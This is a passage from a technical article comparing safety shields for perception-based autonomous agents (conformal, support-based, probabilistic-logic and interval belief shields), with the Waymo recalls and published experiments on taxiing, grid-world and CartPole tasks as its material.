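The 7,000 crossings do not give a failure rate, because Waymo's account does not include the number of requests or the number of cars that waited too long. It also omits how often the person answering a request told the car to wait, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the stops were needless.

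### Comparable events in 2026

When Waymo cars blocked San Francisco traffic again in 2026, some had run out of charge while idling in gridlock after the Fourth of July celebrations, according to Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. A stationary car is therefore not enough to show that a detector or a safety rule stopped it.

The flooding on 18 November is harder to classify. *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in The Machine Record's register of incidents, describes one car that blocked a flooded junction and another disabled elsewhere. Waymo had reduced its fleet before the storm, and it paused the service at around 11 a.m. A car standing in water may have refused to go further, which could be over-blocking, or it may have driven in too deep, which suggests a missed hazard. Six months earlier,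 Waymo had recalled its cars because, on faster roads, they might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane that was possibly too flooded to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

Other recalls also involved too little caution. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. This has the same effect as a false "washed" label, because the car acts on a permission it does not have. Waymo corrected the software in November 2025, but on 6 November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

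NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons why cars entered freeway construction zones at speed. They failed to recognise the zone, or they wrongly gave priority to avoiding another hazard. Lowering the detection threshold for construction zones might help with the first problem but not the second, because the car would still choose wrongly between the two hazards.

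Eleven more incidents in closed freeway lanes followed between 1 October and 9 November, without collisions or injuries. California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the resulting recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. For now, the remedy prevents the error by keeping the cars off freeways altogether.

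A separate recall on the same day concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled to them by hand. No published account links this fault to the changes Waymo made after the power cut, when police had also been directing traffic. Software that crosses dark junctions more decisively could plausibly be more likely to move off against an officer's signal, but Waymo's cars may have had trouble with hand signals all along. To find out, investigators would need to compare how often the cars obeyed such signals before and after the update.

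## What happens if the shield guards against every state it cannot rule out?

When Waymo's cars were unsure about a dark junction, they asked a person. A shield with nobody to ask can still avoid relying on a single label. It can keep a set C of the states the world may be in, and permit an action only if the action is safe in all of them:

allowed(C) = { a : a is in allowed(s) for every state s in C }

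Here allowed(s) is the set of actions an ordinary shield would permit if it knew the state was s. As long as C contains the true state, the ordinary shield would also permit every action that survives. But adding a state to C can only remove actions, so a useful C must contain the true state and few others. One design derives C from the detector's past errors, while an older one derives it from everything the agent has done and observed.

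### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, the technique behind the calibrated spill threshold described earlier, can also turn a classifier's outputs into sets of labels that contain the correct label with a chosen probability. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it needs no assumptions about the model and very few about the data. The basic version, as described by Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, uses n labelled pictures that the network never saw in training:

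1. For each picture, subtract the probability that the network gave to the correct label from 1. A high score means that the network was badly wrong.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For a tolerated error rate α, let q be the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new picture, include every label to which the network gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

The set leaves out the true label only if the new picture's score is above q. This happens with probability at most α if the new picture is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 pictures is equally likely. The proof uses the same ranking argument as for the spill threshold.

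For example, suppose the delivery robot's network distinguishes dry floor, water and oil, and engineers calibrate it on 99 pictures. For 90% confidence, q is the 90th score, say 0.85, and the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. For 99%, q is the highest score, say 0.96, and 0.04 is enough:

| Network's probabilities (dry, water, oil) | Set at 90% confidence | Set at 99% confidence |
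|---|---|---|
| 0.94, 0.05, 0.01 | dry | dry, water |
| 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | dry, water | dry, water, oil |

The guarantee holds even for a terrible network, but the sets are then too large to be useful. The guarantee also holds only on average. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the basic version tends to miss the true label too often on hard cases and to be overcautious on easy ones.

### The conformal shield

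Scarbro and colleagues start with a shield for an agent that always knows its state. For each state and action, a model checker computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a few steps if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield permits the action if this probability is at most λ. The shield level is 1 − λ, so a level of 0.9 allows a risk of up to 10%. The conformal shield permits only the actions that pass this test for every state in the prediction set from the latest image.

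Some earlier shields compared each action with the safest one available, so they always allowed at least one action. Scarbro and colleagues instead apply the same limit, λ, in every state. They prove that if an agent has perfect perception and never gets stuck, its probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. This bound is weak for long runs, since a λ of 10% gives 96% after 30 steps. They also show that a fixed limit can lead even an agent with perfect perception into a stuck state with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

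*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for planning around the worst state in the set. It considers an agent that wants the best result it can count on with probability 1 − α. If the agent knows only that the set contains the true state with that probability, preparing for the worst state in the set is the right rule. But *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) adds that the agent gets the best possible guarantee only if the set is chosen with the results of its actions in mind. The conformal shield chooses its sets from the network's scores alone, so a set may include a state that blocks the only useful action, even when another set with the same coverage would have left that action available.

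### Where the guarantee can fail

Scarbro and colleagues want to guarantee that each permitted action meets the limit λ with probability at least 1 − α, assuming perfect perception afterwards. They have not proved this, because the shield changes which states the agent visits, and the calibration pictures may no longer be typical of what the camera sees.

Suppose 90% of the calibration pictures show an aircraft near the centre of a taxiway, and the sets contain the true state for 98% of them. The other 10% show it near the edge, and the sets contain the true state for only 68% of those. The average is 95%, as promised. If the shielded aircraft spends 40% of its time near the edge, the average falls to 86%. If the shield keeps the aircraft closer to the centre, the average rises, but nobody knows in advance which will happen.

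Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new pictures with the shield running, recalibrating and repeating, but they leave this to future work. Each recalibration changes the shield, which changes the pictures again. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. In their example, pedestrians react to how a car drives, so data from a slow car do not describe how pedestrians behave in front of a faster one. Their car starts with a margin known to be safe, such as 2 metres around a pedestrian's predicted path, and recalibrates on what it observes. Before each change of plan, it widens the margin by as much as the change could alter the pedestrian's path. This keeps the guarantee valid throughout, but it requires a known limit on how strongly pedestrians react to the car.

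Other researchers have tried to solve the same problem. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) also adds an offset to carry a threshold from one policy to the next. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that standard corrections compare the data before and after the change, which is difficult for high-dimensional data such as images. It instead limits how far a new policy may depart from one known to be safe. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2025) calibrates an object detector in a way that tolerates changes in the states a robot visits.

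Even with ideal calibration, errors accumulate over a run. If they are independent, the probability that all 30 sets in a 30-step run contain the true state is 21% at a confidence of 0.95, 74% at 0.99 and 86% at 0.995. The confidence is also an average over all pictures, including those on which the shield permits nothing. If half of the sets contained every possible state, the other half, on which the agent acts, would need to contain the true state only 90% of the time to give 95% overall.

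### The taxiing study

Scarbro and colleagues tested their shield on a version of the taxiing task in which a small simulated robot with a camera replaced the aircraft. They collected 5,500 images of the taxiway from random positions, using 60% for training and 15% (825 images) each for calibration and testing. The network sorted the distance from the centre line into five ranges and the heading into three, which gives 15 states. At each step the agent could go straight, turn left or turn right, and in the published model a disturbance replaced the chosen action 10% of the time. A run started at the centre, facing straight ahead, and failed if the agent left the taxiway or turned too far.

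The researchers compared confidence levels of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.995 and shield levels of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. At a confidence of 0.995, the calibration formula picks the fourth-highest of the 825 scores, so a few unusual pictures largely determine the size of every set.

The study calculated the probability of failing, getting stuck or finishing instead of driving the robot through whole runs. It counted how often each true state produced each prediction set in the test images, and a model checker computed the probabilities from these counts for runs of 1 to 30 steps. This treats the errors at different steps as independent, as in the confusion-matrix analyses described earlier. The study repeated the calculation for agents that chose the worst permitted action, a random one or the safest one.

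The baseline shield treated the same network's single best estimate as correct. It permitted at least one action in every state, so the baseline never got stuck. All the stuck runs under the conformal shield therefore came from uncertainty about the state.

Higher confidence made failure less likely, but it enlarged the sets of states the shield had to guard against and made the agent more likely to get stuck. Raising the shield level also left more sets without a permitted action. At a confidence of 0.95, raising the shield level made failures rarer and stuck runs only slightly more common, and the agent could finish more runs than the baseline. At higher confidence levels, the agent got stuck so often that it finished fewer runs than the baseline.

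### Why stuck runs lower the failure count

A stuck run ends early, and a run that has ended can no longer fail. More stuck runs therefore mean fewer failures, even if the shield makes no better decisions. Let f be the probability of failing at each step and g the probability of getting stuck. Over n steps,

P(fail) = f / (f + g) × [1 − (1 − f − g)ⁿ]

Suppose the risk of failing stays at 2% per step in runs of 30 steps:

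| Chance of getting stuck per step | Runs that fail | Runs that get stuck | Runs that finish | Failures per finished run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 0% | 55% | 0.8 |
| 5% | 25% | 63% | 11% | 2.2 |
| 20% | 9% | 91% | 0.06% | about 157 |

The share of failed runs falls by four fifths, although every step is just as dangerous as before. If an operator restarted each stuck run until one finished, the shield that got stuck most often would cause by far the most failures. The lower failure count would reflect a real improvement if a person took over each stuck run and drove the aircraft in safely. Scarbro and colleagues list several responses to a stuck state, including taking another picture, halting, alerting an operator and going straight, but their study ends each run when it gets stuck.

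Medical statisticians call such outcomes competing risks. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains that when one outcome occurs more often, another occurs less often. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* recommends reporting each outcome separately. For a shield, this means publishing separate figures for failures, stuck runs and finished runs.

The share of finished runs is the most informative of the three measures here, because the agent getting stuck can only lower it. The result at a confidence of 0.95 is therefore good evidence that the conformal shield prevented some failures by choosing better actions. The low failure rates at 0.99 and 0.995 are much weaker evidence of this, and Scarbro and colleagues attribute them to the agent getting stuck.

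### Tracking every possible state

The conformal shield builds each set from one picture. An earlier design by Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, uses the whole history instead. It starts with the set B of all states in which the agent might begin. After an action a and an observation o, the new set is

B′ = { s′ : s′ can follow some state in B under a, and s′ can produce o }

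The states the shield cannot rule out are those with a probability above zero, which together form the support of the agent's belief. The shield does not need the probabilities, because a rule that tolerates no risk forbids any action that might cause a crash, whether the chance is 50% or one in a million. It permits an action only if every set of possible states that could result from it still allows a safe continuation. Unlike the conformal shield, it therefore accounts for future uncertainty about the state.

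Carr and colleagues note that a shield that only avoids bad states may end up blocking every action. Their shield also keeps the agent out of states from which it cannot reach its goal. An agent that keeps trying all the permitted actions will eventually reach the goal, although the shield does not push it there and there is no limit on how long that takes.

They tested the shield on six tasks in small grid worlds, where agents trained for 5,000 episodes. In some tests they removed the shield after 1,000 episodes, either suddenly or by applying it less and less often. The average numbers of violations for one learning method were:

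| Shield | Violations during training | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| always on | 0 | 0 |
| removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| phased out | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the proof, because the shield had a correct list of what could happen in each task. The shield also sped up learning. In a maze with traps, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps, while one that chose at random among the actions the shield permitted reached the exit after about 47. A shielded agent could therefore find the reward early in training. Phasing the shield out preserved most of the benefit, and Carr and colleagues suggest doing this when a shield is too strict and an occasional violation is acceptable.

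The shield made little difference in a task called Evade, in which the agent has to reach a door without being caught by a faster robot. It seldom blocked a move, and when it did, the agent usually had an equally good one or could scan the grid to shrink the set of possible states. The blocked moves were unlikely to cause a collision, so agents without a shield rarely collided with the robot when they made them. An agent moving at random reached the door about 1% of the time without the shield and 8% with it.

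In these tasks, some observations ruled out states with certainty, which a camera and a neural network cannot do. In the maze, for example, the agent always knew whether it was standing on a trap. Suppose a detector misses 1% of spills and raises a false alarm on 1% of dry patches. Neither report then rules anything out, since a spill can produce "no spill" and a dry floor can produce "spill". The support-based shield would keep both states in its set after every picture, however rare the detector's errors were. An engineer could treat very rare errors as impossible, but the shield's guarantee would then fail whenever one occurred.

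The number of possible sets is also a problem. Even the 15 taxiing states can form 32,767 sets, so Scarbro and colleagues suggest computing permitted actions only for the sets that occur. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses smaller sub-shields to limit how many states the shield has to consider at once.

### When two states demand opposite actions

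Until now the delivery robot could stand still safely, so a larger set of possible states could delay it but not leave it without a permitted action. Suppose the laboratory builds a lock, a small chamber with one door to the clean room and another to a quarantine bay for dirty equipment. A contaminated robot must not enter the clean room, and a clean one must not enter the bay. Once the robot enters the lock, the door behind it closes, and a fire rule forbids it from stopping there.

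| Action | If the wheels are clean | If the wheels are contaminated | If both are possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| enter the clean room | permitted | blocked | blocked |
| enter the quarantine bay | blocked | permitted | blocked |
| stay in the lock | blocked | blocked | blocked |

One of the two doors is always safe, and a shield given the true state can permit it. If the shield cannot rule out either state, it can permit neither door, because each is unsafe in one of the states. The robot then stays in the lock by default, which breaks the fire rule.

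The taxiing model contains a similar pair of states. At the far left of the taxiway, an aircraft that points left has to turn right, because going straight would take it off the edge. If it already points right, another right turn would exceed the heading limit. If the shield cannot rule out either heading, it permits no action.

The conformal shield assumes perfect perception in later steps, so it lets the robot into the lock, where an ambiguous picture of the wheels leaves it stuck. The support-based shield looks further ahead and keeps the robot out unless the robot is guaranteed to know the state of its wheels once inside. A detector that can err in both directions never provides that guarantee, so the robot waits outside forever. If the rule also requires a delivery and the lock is the only way in, no plan satisfies the rule and the shield permits no action from the first step. The support-based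 shield had the same problem on the taxiing task in a 2026 comparison by Scarbro and Mangal, which used both designs as baselines.

### How caution becomes over-blocking

The shield blocks an action if it is unsafe in any state in the set, however improbable that state is. Suppose a network in the lock gives a 95% probability that the wheels are clean, and the conformal threshold is 0.04, as in the earlier example at 99% confidence. The 5% probability of contamination exceeds this threshold, so the shield closes the clean-room door. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.5% adds the true state to the set for only about 4.5% of all pictures, but it can also add false states to sets that already contained the true one, and each false state may block a safe action.

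If the network's probabilities are accurate, blocking at 4% treats a miss as 24 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio comes from how badly the network did on its worst calibration picture, not from the harm either error does. With a better network, the threshold might rise to 0.30, and the shield would then open the clean-room door on a picture with a 25% chance of contamination, because it only has to be right 99% of the time on average. The conformal shield can also be too lax when the danger is spread over several states. With a threshold of 0.04, it excludes three hazardous states with a probability of 3% each, although their combined probability is 9%.

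The support-based shield never drops a state that is still possible, so its only errors are unnecessary blocks. If 20 of every 1,000 robots that arrive at the lock are contaminated and the detector can produce both misses and false alarms, the shield stops all 1,000, 980 of them needlessly. In the earlier threshold example, with the same counts, blocking everything was the best policy only if one miss was worse than 833 false alarms.

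## Does weighing states by their probability do better?

The support-based shield needlessly stopped 980 of the 1,000 robots that arrived at the lock, because Carr and colleagues designed it to track which states are possible but not how probable they are. Suppose the shield instead opens a door whenever entering is safe with a probability of at least 95%. As before, 20 of the robots are contaminated. If the detector reports "contaminated" for 90% of contaminated robots and 5% of clean ones (invented figures), the results are:

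| Detector's report | Clean robots | Contaminated robots | Probability that the wheels are clean | Clean-room door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "clean" | 931 | 2 | 99.8% | opens |
| "contaminated" | 49 | 18 | 73% | stays closed |

This shield needlessly stops 49 robots instead of 980, but it lets 2 contaminated robots into the clean room. That is an improvement unless one contamination is worse than about 466 needless blocks. The other 67 robots get stuck in the lock because neither door reaches 95% for them. The benefit also depends on the probabilities being accurate.

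### Making dangerous actions rarer

One early design uses probabilities without blocking anything outright. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, change how often the agent chooses each action. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the agent's own policy picks action a in situation s. The shielded policy is

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s)

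Here P(safe | s, a) is the probability that the action is safe. A logic program computes it from hand-written rules and the detector's scores. P_π(safe | s) is the average of these probabilities over the policy's choices, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023), an article by the study's first author, works through the case of a car at a red light. The network gives an 80% probability that something is in the way ahead, and a rule says that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The average for the whole policy is 0.592, which gives:

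| Action | Original policy | Probability that it is safe | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| do nothing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| brake | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| turn left | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| turn right | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.27 |

The probability of a safe choice rises from 59% to 76%. Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is never less safe than the original, as measured by the shield's own safety model. Their formula gives the gain as the variance of the actions' safety probabilities divided by their average, so shielding doesn't help when all the actions are equally dangerous.

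Such a shield gets stuck only if every action the policy might choose is certain to be unsafe, but it never rules out an action that has any chance of being safe. If the original policy accelerated 99% of the time and braked 1% of the time, the shielded car would still accelerate about 97% of the time. Chatterji and Acar (2024) note in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the method does not guarantee safety at each step. It only makes the agent safer on average than it would be unshielded.

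The policy itself therefore has to improve. During training, Yang and colleagues add a penalty that grows as the shielded policy becomes less safe. A penalty weight between 0.1 and 1 worked best. With a weight of 5, the agents earned less reward than with the best weight in all six test tasks, and they broke the rules more often.

### Does rounding the detector's scores do harm?

The six tasks were two versions of each of three simple games. The agent had to collect stars without entering a fire, collect stars while avoiding moving ghosts, or drive around a track without touching the grass. The sensors were neural networks with more than 99% accuracy on test images. The probabilistic shield used the networks' scores directly, while a conventional yes-or-no shield needed each score rounded to 0 or 1.

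With these sensors, Yang and colleagues report violations 24.5% lower and returns 6.5% higher for the probabilistic shield. These percentages are points on a normalised scale, not relative changes. Averaged over the six tasks, the published violation scores are about 0.33 for the probabilistic shield and 0.55 for the yes-or-no shield.

Yang and colleagues conclude that rounding harms safety even when sensors are this accurate. But the gap was just as large, at 25.7 points, with perfect sensors, which leave nothing to round. The yes-or-no shield's violation score was slightly lower with imperfect sensors (0.55) than with perfect ones (0.58).

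About 70% of the gap came from the two driving tasks, where the sensors showed the grass but not the car's momentum. In those tasks, the yes-or-no shield led to more violations than no shield at all, even when the sensors made no errors. Yang and colleagues explain that when sensors leave out something important, an agent has to act a little unsafely to learn. The probabilistic shield's advantage therefore probably came mostly from how it trained the agent, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether keeping a detector's uncertainty prevents violations.

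### Looking further ahead

The basic version of this shield considers only the next action. Looking further ahead helped in the game with ghosts, but the computation soon became impractical:

| Steps ahead | Sensors needed | Time per evaluation | Violation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 27 s | not measured |

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, avoid most of this computation by shielding "options", which are actions that last several steps, such as driving to the next junction. The safety of an option o is the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps:

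P(safe | s, o) = average over possible runs of [P(safe | s₀, a₀) × P(safe | s₁, a₁) × …]

A neural network learns this value from experience, so the shield does not need a model of how the world responds to actions. The shield then applies Yang and colleagues' formula to options instead of single actions.

The test took place in a simulated city where pedestrians blocked the shortest route during school hours. On one map, the agent had to repeat its previous move on 30% of steps, as if by inertia. The option shield reduced violations there by 98% compared with the one-step shield when the network was trained in advance, and by 75% when it was trained alongside the agent. On a larger map, the agent with the one-step shield committed few violations but never learned to reach its goal, while agents with the option shield learned to reach it.

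Ascari and colleagues used noise-free sensors and hand-designed options, so their results show the value of looking ahead but not how the shield handles wrong labels. With a real detector, the product could exaggerate the danger. Suppose five steps each have a 90% chance of being safe because one blurred object might be a hazard. The product is 0.9⁵, or 59%. But if the object is a hazard on all five steps or on none, the option has a 90% chance of being safe.

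### Remembering earlier observations

Yang and colleagues' shield judges each situation from the current sensor readings. A belief also uses the earlier ones. After the agent takes action a and the detector outputs o, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each state s′:

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / N

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The sum runs over all previous states s, and N makes the new probabilities add up to 1. As before, Z(o | s′) is the probability that the detector outputs o in state s′.

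Memory can help even when the planner stays the same. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers, Krale and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner in a small grid world where its only observations were photographs of flowers, with a different species for each cell. The planner scored 56.6 when it combined all the photographs in a belief and 45.1 when it used only the latest one. With perfect recognition, it scored 57.8.

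To turn a belief into a shield, a designer can add up the probabilities of all the states in which an action is safe:

score of a = sum of b(s) over all states s for which a is in allowed(s)

The shield permits the action if the score is at least β. By the rule given earlier, setting β to 0.95 means counting a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Scarbro and Mangal call this kind of shield "Single-Belief". Its weakness is that it treats the estimated values of Z as exact, although they come from a limited number of test pictures.

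### The interval shield

Scarbro and Mangal's main design replaces each value of Z with a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval, a standard interval for proportions. For example, if a detector missed none of 50 test spills, the 95% interval for its miss rate runs from 0 to 7.1%. With no misses in 500 spills, the upper end falls to 0.7%.

A detector with 16 possible outputs in each of 16 states has 256 such probabilities. To be 95% sure that all 256 intervals are right, a designer can divide the 5% chance of error among them, which leaves about 0.02% for each. The interval estimated from 50 spills then widens to about 17%. Scarbro and Mangal note that this division is overcautious because errors in the estimates tend to be related.

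With intervals for Z, the same history can lead to many different beliefs. The shield keeps a set of beliefs that contains them all, which it describes by a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each state. At every step it does the following:

1. It updates the beliefs for the agent's latest action, using the known transition probabilities.
2. It updates them for the detector's output, allowing every value of Z within the intervals.
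3. It finds the lowest and highest probability that each state can now have. These become the new limits.
4. For each action, it finds the lowest score that any belief within the limits gives.
5. It permits the action if this worst-case score is at least β.

The exact set of possible beliefs soon becomes too complicated to compute, so the limits enclose a somewhat larger set. The shield can block more actions as a result, but it won't permit any action that the exact set would rule out.

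Scarbro and Mangal illustrate the calculation with two states that do not change over time. At first, the probability of state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The detector then gives an output that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The new probability of state 1 is lowest when it started at 0.4 and the output was as unlikely as possible in state 1 and as likely as possible in state 2:

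(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.28 / 0.52 = 7/13 ≈ 0.538

The opposite choices give the highest value, 27/31 (about 0.871). An action that is safe only in state 1 has a worst-case score of 7/13 (about 0.538), so the shield blocks it at β = 0.6 but would permit it at β = 0.5.

A single belief based on the middle of each range would give state 1 a probability of 0.4/0.55, or about 73%, and permit the action at β = 0.6. The interval shield's caution can also create a stuck state. Suppose the only other action is safe only in state 2, as with the two doors of the lock. That action's worst-case score is 4/31, or about 13%, so the interval shield permits neither action.

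### Five shields on four tasks

Scarbro and Mangal compared the interval and single-belief shields with three others. The first uses only the current observation and treats all states as equally likely before each picture. The second approximates the interval shield by tracking 500 sampled beliefs, and the third is the support-based shield.

A trained controller proposed the actions in every test. Each run ended in one of three ways: the agent entered an unsafe state (failed), the shield permitted no action (stuck), or neither happened within the time limit (finished). Every condition had 200 runs. In the "uniform" tests, the program drew new detector error rates from within the intervals for each run.

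The first task was a 16-state version of the TaxiNet taxiing problem, with runs of 20 steps. The next table shows each shield at the β that gave it the fewest failures under uniform perception, with a second row for the single belief. The last column divides failures by finished runs, which matters if an operator restarts every stuck run.

| Shield on TaxiNet | β | Failed | Stuck | Finished | Failures per finished run |
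|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| interval | 0.90 | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% | 0.48 |
| sampled beliefs | 0.95 | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47% | 0.56 |
| single belief | 0.95 | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% | 0.72 |
| single belief | 0.90 | 36% | 1% | 63% | 0.57 |
| current observation | 0.95 | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% | none finished |
| support-based | – | 9% | 91% | 0% | none finished |

Memory helped on this task. The two shields with the lowest failure rates were useless because none of their runs finished. Lowering β to 0.85 for the current-observation shield removed the stuck runs, but 64% of runs then failed.

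The case for intervals over a single belief is weaker. At β = 0.90, the interval shield had 10.5 fewer failures per 100 runs than the single-belief shield but 20.5 more stuck runs. The interval shield is therefore better if a failure is more than about twice as bad as getting stuck. The margin of error on the difference in failures is about 9 per 100 runs.

In a second, "adversarial" set of tests, Scarbro and Mangal searched the intervals for the error rates that made the agent fail most often. Both shields then had almost the same ratio of failures to finished runs (0.63 for the interval shield and 0.64 for the single-belief shield) at the β that let each finish the most runs. The search targeted the interval shield, so this test was hardest on it. But the single-belief shield also did better in another adversarial series, which used intervals of different widths. At its best setting, it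 failed in 29.5% of runs and got stuck in 0.5%, compared with 27% and 19.5% for the interval shield.

The Obstacle task depends more on memory because the agent crosses a grid with 50 states, but the detector has only three possible outputs. Under uniform perception, the interval shield failed in about 6% of runs, got stuck in 80% and finished only 14%. The single-belief shield failed in 16%, got stuck in 52.5% and finished 31.5%. The current-observation and support-based shields both got stuck in 99% of runs.

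### Where the simplest shield was enough

In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The detector has a separate output for each of the 82 states, and one observation usually identifies the state well enough. The interval shield required too much computation for this task, but the other four shields finished between 98.5% and 99.5% of runs, without getting stuck.

It was also too slow for Refuel, where an agent has to avoid obstacles and reach a fuel station before its tank is empty. Scarbro and Mangal hid the fuel warning and the crash signal from the agent, so it had to infer both dangers. The support-based shield was not feasible either. Under uniform perception, the other three gave these results:

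| Shield on Refuel | Fewest failures: failed / stuck / finished | Most finished runs: failed / stuck / finished |
|---|---|---|
| current observation | 0% / 97.5% / 2.5% | 3% / 0% / 97% |
| single belief | 0% / 84% / 16% | 0.5% / 37.5% / 62% |
| sampled beliefs | 0% / 100% / 0% | 0.5% / 81% / 18.5% |

At β = 0.50, the shield without memory finished 97% of runs, far more than either of the other shields. Per 100 runs, the single-belief shield at the same threshold had 2.5 fewer failures but 37.5 more stuck runs than the shield without memory, so it is the better choice only if a failure is more than 15 times as bad as getting stuck.

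The 97% may be due mostly to the controller. It used the last ten observations and actions, and a trained controller had solved the original version of the task almost perfectly. A lenient shield without memory may have let the controller act without interfering. The study includes no runs without a shield, so it can't show how many failures any of the shields prevented.

### The test against conformal sets

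A separate test compared these designs with the conformal shield, which permits only actions that are safe for every state in a prediction set. It used the same taxiing task but took its detector errors from the earlier conformal study, so its percentages differ from those above. Under uniform perception, the results were:

| Shield | Setting | Failed | Stuck | Finished | Failures per finished run |
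|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conformal | confidence 0.995 | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% | 6.3 |
| conformal | confidence 0.95 | 75% | 0% | 25% | 3.0 |
| interval | β = 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% | 1.5 |
| single belief | β = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% | 1.2 |

The conformal shield had the lowest failure rate because it stopped most runs early. At a confidence of 0.95 it never got stuck, but three quarters of the runs failed. Both belief-based shields had fewer failures per finished run than the conformal shield. The single-belief shield had slightly fewer than the interval shield, though its failure rate was higher.

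The comparison tested only three confidence levels for the conformal shield, and a level between 0.95 and 0.99 might have struck a better balance. The published margins of error for the belief-based shields also match 100 runs each, not the stated 200. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap as wide as 2% of runs finished against 22% or 38%.

### A stricter threshold can fail more often

Raising β did not always reduce failures, although it should make the agent safer because the shield then requires more certainty. On TaxiNet under uniform perception, the interval shield failed in 43.5% of runs at β = 0.85, 25.5% at 0.90 and 34% at 0.95. More runs also got stuck at 0.95 than at 0.90. The rise in failures could be partly chance, since each setting had 200 runs. Under adversarial perception, failures fell steadily as β increased.

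Another possible explanation is how the test handled blocked actions. When the shield rejected the controller's proposal, the program picked one of the permitted actions at random. A higher β leads to more rejections, so the program picks more actions at random. A random turn may be safe at that moment but take the aircraft closer to the edge, where the next wrong label is more dangerous. Choosing the permitted action with the highest score, or the controller's second choice, might avoid some of these failures.

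### How much the guarantee promises

Scarbro and Mangal prove that if the true error rates lie within the intervals, every permitted action is safe with a probability of at least β. For a run of H steps, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is then at least

β^H

provided that a safe action always keeps the agent inside the safe region, as it did in these four tasks. The bound shrinks quickly with the length of the run. On TaxiNet, β = 0.90 guarantees only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, over 20 steps, although 74.5% of the runs avoided failure. At β = 0.95, the guarantee is 36%, and the observed figure was 66%.

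The guarantee is correct but too weak to reassure an operator. Guaranteeing 90% safety over 20 steps would require a β of about 0.995. Over 200 steps, it would require about 0.9995, which means weighting a miss roughly 1,900 times as heavily as a false alarm. A shield that strict would probably get stuck in most runs. Stuck runs also count as safe, so the guarantee does not cover progress.

### The price of computing the worst case

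On TaxiNet, the interval shield took an average of 83.1 milliseconds per step on a server processor, about 8,800 times as long as the single-belief shield's 9.4 microseconds. A car moving at 30 metres a second travels 2.5 metres in 83.1 milliseconds. TaxiNet has only 16 states, and a realistic model of a street would have far more. The approximation with sampled beliefs took 21.2 milliseconds on TaxiNet and 383.9 on Refuel, and it loses the guarantee because the sample may not include the worst belief.

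The enlarged set of beliefs makes the interval shield stricter than its β suggests. Scarbro and Mangal found that the shield's worst-case scores were, on average, about 0.05 lower than the lowest scores they found by sampling. So at β = 0.90, the shield could block an action whose true worst-case score was 0.94. Sampling can miss the worst cases, so the real difference may be smaller.

### Errors outside the intervals

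An interval based on test pictures covers the uncertainty from having few pictures, but not a change in the surroundings, such as a dirty lens or a new type of floor. Collecting more pictures can make this problem worse because it narrows the interval. After 500 test spills without a miss, the shield uses a miss rate of at most 0.7%, even if the detector misses 5% of spills in a new building.

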